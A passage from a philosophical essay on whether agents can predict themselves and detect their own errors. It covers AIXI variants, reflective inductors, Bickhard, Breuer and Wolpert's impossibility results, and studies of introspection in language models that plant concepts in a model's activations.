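These theorems don't establish that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. That also requires, roughly, that the gap between the best possible policy and the agent's model of its own policy not become much larger after the agent takes an action it wouldn't have expected of itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* reports that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that a corresponding condition fails for the simplicity-weighted mixtures they study.

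### An agent that belongs to its hypotheses

Self-AIXI still treats itself and its environment as separate, in that it learns nothing about one from learning about the other. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe an agent whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe. Each hypothesis predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do.

This makes the agent's own actions evidence about its surroundings. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that knows its opponent is a copy can take its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues side with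 those who treat such evidence as a reason.

The agent must also give every possible action a positive probability, however sure it is of its own choice. If it gave an action zero probability, its predictions about that action would again be 0 divided by 0.

Meulemans and colleagues introduce the reflective universal inductor to find a set of universes that can contain such agents. They represent each universe as a program that outputs a stream of bits and can consult an oracle. The inductor is a weighted average of all these programs' predictions. The oracle answers questions about the inductor, such as whether the inductor gives the next bit more than a 60% probability of being 1. So the inductor's predictions and the oracle's answers depend on each other.

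Meulemans and colleagues prove that some oracle and inductor fit together in this way. Their proof works for any initial weights that are positive for every program and a computer can approximate from below. They also prove that in any universe from the set, the inductor's predictions almost certainly become accurate in the long run, even if the universe contains agents that use the inductor.

The construction has two main limitations. Before each bit of output, a program must fix a limit on how many times it will consult the oracle, so agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. All agents that share the oracle must also start with the same weights. A reflective oracle has neither restriction, but when a machine might run forever without an output, the oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. The inductor leaves that probability unassigned. It isn't clear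 whether a given set of weights determines a unique inductor.

| | AIXI | Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Embedded agent with a reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Its observations | Its observations and its actions, separately | Its observations and actions together |
| Can its hypotheses include its own policy? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How it plans | Over an infinite future | One action, then its predicted behaviour | A limited number of steps |
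| Main limitation | Can't represent agents like itself | Nobody has proved that it comes to behave like AIXI | Limited oracle use and shared initial weights |

### Predicting an output and knowing what it means

Suppose the heating agent had a reflective oracle and could predict, to any desired precision, the probability that it would store "the hall is warm" tomorrow. The prediction would be about a string of symbols, and Putnam's shuffle would change neither the string nor its probability.

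The same goes for the reflective universal inductor, which predicts bits. Meulemans and colleagues choose the code that turns those bits into actions and observations, so they, not the inductor, supply the interpretation. If two of its hypotheses produce the same bits, one by simulating a caretaker and the other by simulating a timer, no future observation will be evidence for one over the other.

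3-Lisp is designed to distinguish handling symbols from referring to things. The expression 2 + 2 designates the number four, and the interpreter replaces it with the numeral 4. Des Rivières notes that the computer contains numerals but not numbers. The expression '4 designates the numeral itself. So a program can refer to its own expressions and change how the interpreter handles them, but the interpreter only manipulates expressions and doesn't need access to the number four to do so.

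The results on self-prediction therefore give the most support to the view that approximate self-knowledge is enough. They show that an ideal agent can know its own output probabilities to within any margin of error, and can have hypotheses about itself, without a hierarchy of ever stronger agents.

Oracles that a program can approximate in the limit leave Tarski's view intact, because predicting outputs is easier than defining truth. Arithmetic can define such an oracle's answers, but it can't define truth for all its own sentences, so a machine with the oracle can't decide which arithmetical sentences are true. The machine could still correctly predict every arithmetical sentence it will assert, even if many of those sentences are false.

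The gap between prediction and meaning favours views on which meaning depends on something besides the self-model. Those who think symbols need an outside interpreter can accept all these theorems and still hold that the theorems are about uninterpreted strings. A defender of teleosemantics can add that learning is a kind of selection. An embedded agent gives more weight to hypotheses that predict its actions well, so the parts of those hypotheses that track the agent could acquire the function of representing it. But learning rewards correct predictions of bits, which raises the problem of the frog again. The function might be to track the hall, or only the readings that arrive from it.

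A program for a real computer would settle the question about prediction, for practical purposes, if it could predict itself and similar programs with a known margin of error and by a known deadline. A logical inductor becomes accurate about itself in the long run, but there is no useful deadline by which it does so. No program can succeed for every machine, so a positive result would have to identify a useful class of machines for which a program can succeed. The finite sets of queries are a start toward such a result.

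Such a program wouldn't settle the question about meaning. Two heating agents could have the same program and the same history of readings, with one in a correctly wired building and the other in the rewired one, where "hall" entries track the kitchen. The agents would make the same predictions about themselves, and both could report that the hall thermometer is broken. But a repairer who goes to the hall would find a broken thermometer only in the correctly wired building. Anyone who thinks that knowing what your words mean is just self-prediction has to explain this difference.

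## Can a system find out that its own model is wrong?

When the heating agent checks its entry "the hall is at 20 degrees", it can compare the entry only with something else it stores, such as the latest thermometer reading, and not with the hall itself. In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky raises the general worry that "true" might be just a word for whatever the speaker already thinks. When you call your own belief true, you compare your idea of what you believe with your idea of how things are, and both ideas are in your head. If you call someone else's belief true, you are only comparing it with your own.

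Yudkowsky answers that beliefs determine what you predict but not what happens. Someone who believes he can fly may step off a cliff without fear, but he will still fall. You can also look down and see that your shoelaces are untied when you thought they were tied. Your eyes turn light into nerve signals, which your brain can compare with its earlier beliefs. The comparison takes place inside your head, but your beliefs don't control the signals from your eyes.

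Recording that a belief was wrong takes more than correcting it. In a well-known experiment that Yudkowsky describes, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Children under about four say that Sally will look for it in the box. They keep track of where the marble is, but not of where Sally thinks it is. An agent with this limitation could correct its beliefs one at a time, but it couldn't record that a belief had been false, so it would never learn which of its sensors are unreliable.

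### Errors that only an observer could see

The philosopher Mark Bickhard (2008), in *The interactivist model*, judges theories of meaning by whether they explain how a system could sometimes detect errors in its own representations. If no system could detect such errors, none could learn from its mistakes.

Bickhard thinks that theories of representation based on correspondence fail. The number of neutrinos that a detector in a mine counts corresponds to fusion in the sun, but no one could learn this from the count alone. Physicists can use the correspondence because they already know about the count, the fusion and the relation between them. If an animal's inner states represented things in the same way, only an observer who could see both the animal and its surroundings could notice a mismatch. The animal would need a second representation of its surroundings to check the first, and the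 second would need checking too.

He makes the same complaint about Millikan's theory that a signal's meaning depends on its evolutionary history. An animal can't consult that history, and two animals with different histories could work identically today.

His own proposal starts with action.

1. A frog flicks its tongue at a fly. Starting the action prepares the frog for some courses of events and not for others.
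2. The action succeeds only in suitable surroundings, so by starting it the frog in effect bets that its surroundings are suitable.
3. If events go beyond what the frog was prepared for, it has lost the bet.
4. The frog can register the loss, because both the preparation and the way the interaction unfolds are processes inside the frog.

A system can test a model of itself if it has a second level that interacts with the first much as the first interacts with its environment. Suppose a machine tries each action three times before giving up. It interacts only with its environment, so it has no way to represent the number three. A second level that interacted with the machine could represent this limit. The second level's expectations about the machine could also fail, so the system could correct its self-model like any other model.

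A washing machine that stops because its drum hasn't filled also detects a failed expectation, though few people would say it has beliefs. Bickhard's account excludes the washing machine because it requires the failure to matter to a system that keeps itself going. The heating agent is a borderline case, since protecting the pipes helps keep it going only because a burst pipe could flood the cellar where its computer stands.

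Bickhard's argument shows that correspondence alone doesn't explain how a system detects errors, but it leaves open whether meaning consists in a correspondence. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet gets no food and could register this, even if the meaning of its signal depends on its ancestors. It could then detect that something went wrong without learning what the signal meant. A defender of teleosemantics can therefore accept that a system finds its errors through failed expectations while keeping a different account of what those errors are about.

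### What a surprise can reveal

Suppose the heating agent stores "the hall is at 20 degrees" and predicts a thermometer reading between 19 and 21, but the thermometer reads 15. The prediction assumed that the hall is at 20 degrees, that the thermometer works, that its wire runs to the right channel, and that the agent reasoned correctly. The mismatch shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

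The agent can use probabilities to compare possible explanations. Suppose it had given a 4% chance to an open window and a 1% chance to a broken thermometer. Suppose also that either would cause a reading of 15 and nothing else would. Ignoring the small chance of both, the reading makes an open window 80% likely and a broken thermometer 20% likely. Now a second thermometer in the hall reads 20. With the window open, this could happen only if the second thermometer were broken, which has a 1% chance. The probability that the first thermometer is broken therefore rises to about 96%.

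These figures come from the model the agent is testing. If the agent has never considered that both thermometers might share a faulty power supply, no series of readings will lead it to that conclusion. It might still notice that all its explanations predict badly.

A good model can still produce a wrong prediction, since an agent that is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. To test its confidence, the agent has to count how often its predictions are right. Over 100 independent predictions made with 90% confidence, a well-calibrated agent expects about 90 successes, with a standard deviation of 3. Only 70 successes would be strong evidence that the agent was overconfident.

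Some errors never cause a surprise. Yudkowsky imagines a photon sent so far into space that the expansion of the universe prevents it from ever returning. He thinks you would be wrong to believe that the photon then ceased to exist, even though no observation could prove it. He also invents a professor who teaches that certain novelists are "post-utopian" because their books show "colonial alienation". The two terms are connected to each other but possibly to nothing else. Students who repeat them pass the exam, so their predictions about the exam succeed even if the words mean nothing.

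The shuffled interpretation in Putnam's argument can't cause a surprise either, because the agent stores the same entries at the same times under both interpretations. An agent in the rewired building has a better chance of noticing the error. If it knows that the hall faces south and the kitchen north, it can expect "hall" entries to rise on sunny afternoons and find that they don't. This check is possible because rewiring changes a few connections and leaves others intact. Putnam's shuffle also reinterprets "south" and "sunny", so the agent can't use them to check the rest.

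An agent that fails to detect the shuffle may not have missed a mistake. If Lewis is right that something besides the agent's entries determines what its terms refer to, then the shuffled interpretation isn't what the agent means, and the agent has no mistake of this kind to find.

### A device inside the system it measures

The agent and its thermometers are part of the building they monitor. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or by chance.

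One reason is that the agent's memory has fewer possible states than the building. A smaller example shows why the result matters for finding errors. A thermometer can only read "warm" or "cold", and the hall it is in is either warm or cold, so together they have four possible states.

| Thermometer | Hall | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| warm | warm | right |
| warm | cold | wrong |
| cold | warm | wrong |
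| cold | cold | right |

The thermometer is in the same state in the first two rows, so nothing in it can distinguish them, even though its reading is right in only one. The same is true of the last two rows.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) states the theorem that an observer can't distinguish two states of the whole system if both leave the observer's own part in the same state, and that at least one such pair always exists. This assumes that something outside the observer can change while the observer stays the same. The assumption would fail for a thermometer that could never be wrong, because then only the first and last rows would be possible, and the reading would tell them apart.

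The theorem also concerns only *present* states, and only the ability to distinguish *all* of them. The agent can still distinguish many states that matter to it, and it can discover tomorrow that today's reading was wrong. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) describes a further difficulty in quantum physics. An observer inside a system has to interact with whatever it inspects, which alters both the object and the observer. In quantum mechanics, this interaction takes place in discrete amounts, which limits how weak it can be.

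A second thermometer could expose the first one's mistakes. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* argues that this starts a regress, because the second observer can't verify its own observations either. The paper compares this to using a stronger formal system to prove that a weaker one is consistent. The regress is a problem if every observer must be checked, but a second thermometer can still reveal a fault in the first even if its own accuracy hasn't been proved.

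### A question that no device can answer

The physicist David Wolpert proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that two devices cannot, in general, each be guaranteed to catch the other's mistakes. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version.

In each possible history of the universe, a device has a setup, which includes how someone prepared it and what question it faces, and it answers "yes" or "no". The device *infers* a variable, such as whether the hall is warm or cold, if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the variable has that value. "Guarantees" means that the answer is correct in every possible history with that setup.

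Wolpert illustrates this with only three histories. In terms of the hall, his example is as follows.

| History | Setup | Hall | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | warm | yes |
| B | 2 | warm | no |
| C | 1 | cold | no |

Setup 1 occurs in histories A and C, and in both the device correctly answers "Is the hall warm?" Setup 2 occurs only in B, where the hall is warm and the device correctly answers "no" to "Is the hall cold?" So the device infers the state of the hall. With setup 2 it could hardly go wrong, since it always answers "no" and the hall is never cold. Wolpert accepts that his definition counts a device as inferring something even if it is right by accident. This makes his negative results stronger, because they apply even to such an easy test.

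His first theorem is that every device fails to infer at least one variable. In the proof, that variable is the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct reply to "Is your answer 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer isn't "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer is "no".

The same argument applies to predictions about the outside world. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Each state of the universe at 11 o'clock in which this intellect is answering "yes" leads to some state at noon. Earlier that morning, someone asks the intellect whether the universe at noon will be *outside* the set of those noon states. If it answers "yes" at 11, the universe ends up inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe ends up outside,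 so both answers are wrong. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, nor would a team of assistants, since the theorem applies to the intellect and its assistants as one device.

The second theorem is that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if they are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose the devices are Alice and Bob. If Bob is asked whether Alice is answering "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob is *not* answering "yes", they can't both be right.

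1. Suppose Bob answers "yes" and is right. Then Alice is answering "yes". If she is right too, Bob is not answering "yes", which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose Bob answers "no" and is right. Then Alice is answering "no". If she is right too, Bob is answering "yes", which is also a contradiction.

One of them could still infer the other. In any group of devices that are independent in this way, at most one can infer all the rest.

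These results hold regardless of the laws of physics or the devices' speed. But they rule out only a *guarantee* of correct answers to every question, and the questions that make a device fail are about its own answers or are constructed from them. Two controllers in the heating system could reliably report each other's broken thermometers without violating either theorem. For devices that are sometimes wrong, Wolpert also obtains a result about the product of two devices' error probabilities, which he compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

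In the 2007 paper, Wolpert writes that a pattern on a display becomes an observation only when a scientist outside the apparatus interprets it. For example, a scientist who watches an encrypted video of a falling tree and can't decode it hasn't observed the fall. He also describes a version without a scientist, in which the setup of the apparatus specifies the question. In both versions, the theory starts with outputs that already count as answers to particular questions, so it doesn't explain how those outputs came to have that meaning.

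### Planting concepts in language models

Researchers have begun to test how well some real systems can report on themselves. A language model processes text by computing large arrays of numbers, called activations. When asked what is happening inside it, a model often replies fluently, but it learned from text full of people describing their own thoughts, so its reply may have no connection with its activations.

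*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model's reports are connected to its activations by changing the activations and checking whether the reports change too. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the study. He set four conditions for a report to count as introspective.

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" may be right only because its training taught it to write that.
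- The dependence must be internal. A model that notices it keeps writing about bread, and concludes that it has bread on its mind, doesn't qualify.
- The model must represent the state as a state of its own before reporting it. Suppose you stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" without having registered anything about itself.

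The procedure had three main steps.

1. Record the activations that a text about some concept produces and subtract those that a neutral text produces. In one case, the concept was text written in capital letters.
2. Tell the model that someone may have planted a thought in it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the recorded pattern to its activations in some trials and leave them alone in others.

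The question in step 2 is meant to deal with the fourth condition, because a planted tendency to write about capital letters isn't in itself a tendency to answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the internal representation that the condition requires.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested. When the pattern was added at the right strength about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, they detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In the example with capital letters, the model reported a planted thought before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. It also called the thought "overly intense", but it may have made up such details. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and that the setting is unnatural. Other research he cites found that models can misdescribe how they do arithmetic.

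Another of his experiments resembles a real check for errors. Lindsey wrote part of the model's reply himself and included an out-of-place word, "bread". When asked about it afterwards, the model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from *before* the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to check what it wrote against a trace of what it was about to write. This is a useful way to detect slips, but anyone who alters the trace can also make the check fail.

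### False alarms and a simpler explanation

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a model that always answered "yes" would detect every planted concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured both in models whose weights are public, using 500 concepts. Its main results concern Google's Gemma3-27B. The researchers tested this model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also tested a version with an internal pattern that causes refusals removed.

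The last two columns of the table are calculated from the two rates, assuming that a concept is present in half of all trials.

| Gemma3-27B | "Yes" when a concept is present | "Yes" when none is | Chance of a concept after "yes" | Chance of a concept after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | about 40% | 42.3% | about 49% | about 51% |
| After assistant training | 10.8% | 0% | close to 100% | 47% |
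| Refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

Before assistant training, the model "detects" more concepts than the finished assistant does, but its answers are worthless. The finished assistant is trustworthy when it answers "yes", but a "no" is almost uninformative. Naming a concept is harder than detecting it. The finished assistant did both in 4.6% of trials, and the version without the refusal pattern did both in 24.1%.

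The wording of the question also matters. Gemma and the larger Qwen3-235B gave no false alarms with either the original wording or a version that offered the model another chance to talk about a concept of its choice. When the researchers asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, false alarms rose and detections fell. When they asked a model to write a scene in which an AI reports on its inner state, it tended to make things up.

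Two tests suggest that the planted patterns don't work only by pushing the model towards answering "yes" to anything. Gemma detected some concepts much more often than others, so the researchers computed the average difference between the patterns of the two groups. If that difference explained everything, exchanging it between the groups should have exchanged their detection rates. Exchanging it lowered the rate for the easily detected concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%, but exchanging everything *except* that difference lowered the rate almost as much, to 44.4%.

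In the second test, the researchers took pairs of concepts, such as bread and justice, and planted "bread minus justice" in some trials and "justice minus bread" in others. These are exact opposites, so if one pushes the model towards "yes" along a single line, the other must push it towards "no". Yet for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported a planted thought in both cases, so such a push may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it. The researchers also traced a likely mechanism, in which some components make the model answer "no" by default and others, which respond to many different disturbances, suppress those components.

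That mechanism makes the ability look more like anomaly detection than self-knowledge, because it responds when activations are unusual for the context. A false belief that someone has held for years produces no such anomaly, and neither experiment tested whether a model can detect that one of its ordinary beliefs is false.

### Who supplies the right answer?

In both studies, the experimenters know which reports are correct because they planted the concepts. They also chose the labels. A pattern counts as "bread" because it came from text about bread, and another language model judges whether the answer names that concept. So we need someone outside the model to confirm its reports, but this leaves open whether the model needs anyone outside it to make accurate reports.

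As far as the study shows, a model can learn to detect planted concepts without anyone telling it which of its reports about them are right. The researchers examined OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published copies from each stage of training. After training on example answers, the model gave more false alarms than correct detections. The ability appeared at the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. It appeared whichever subjects the pairs covered, and leaving out any one subject did not remove it.

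Detection improved when the researchers used correct answers from outside to train one additional list of numbers, which they added to Gemma's activations. It rose by 75 percentage points, even for concepts that weren't used in the training, without more false alarms. The researchers conclude that models have more of this ability than they usually show. The training may instead have taught the model part of the skill, although that is unlikely with such a small addition.

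A model could also test some of its reports by itself, as the heating agent tests a thermometer. It could predict what it is about to write, write it, and compare the two. This doesn't count as introspection under Lindsey's third condition, because the model reads its own output, but the model can still find errors this way.

An experiment on errors that nobody planted would come closer to settling the question for language models. Researchers would first use an independent method to identify a model's false beliefs or faulty calculations. They would then ask the model to pick these out before it has seen their consequences. A second model would attempt the same task with access to everything the first had read and written, but not to its activations. If the first model did reliably better, it would have a way to detect its own errors that an outsider lacks, whereas equal performance would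 mean it was finding them the way anyone else could.

No experiment of this kind could settle the question for errors that will never affect anything the system observes. Most people would agree that some of these, such as a false belief about the distant photon, are errors that nobody will find. To say whether the shuffled interpretation is an error, we would first need to know what makes a word refer to one thing and not another.
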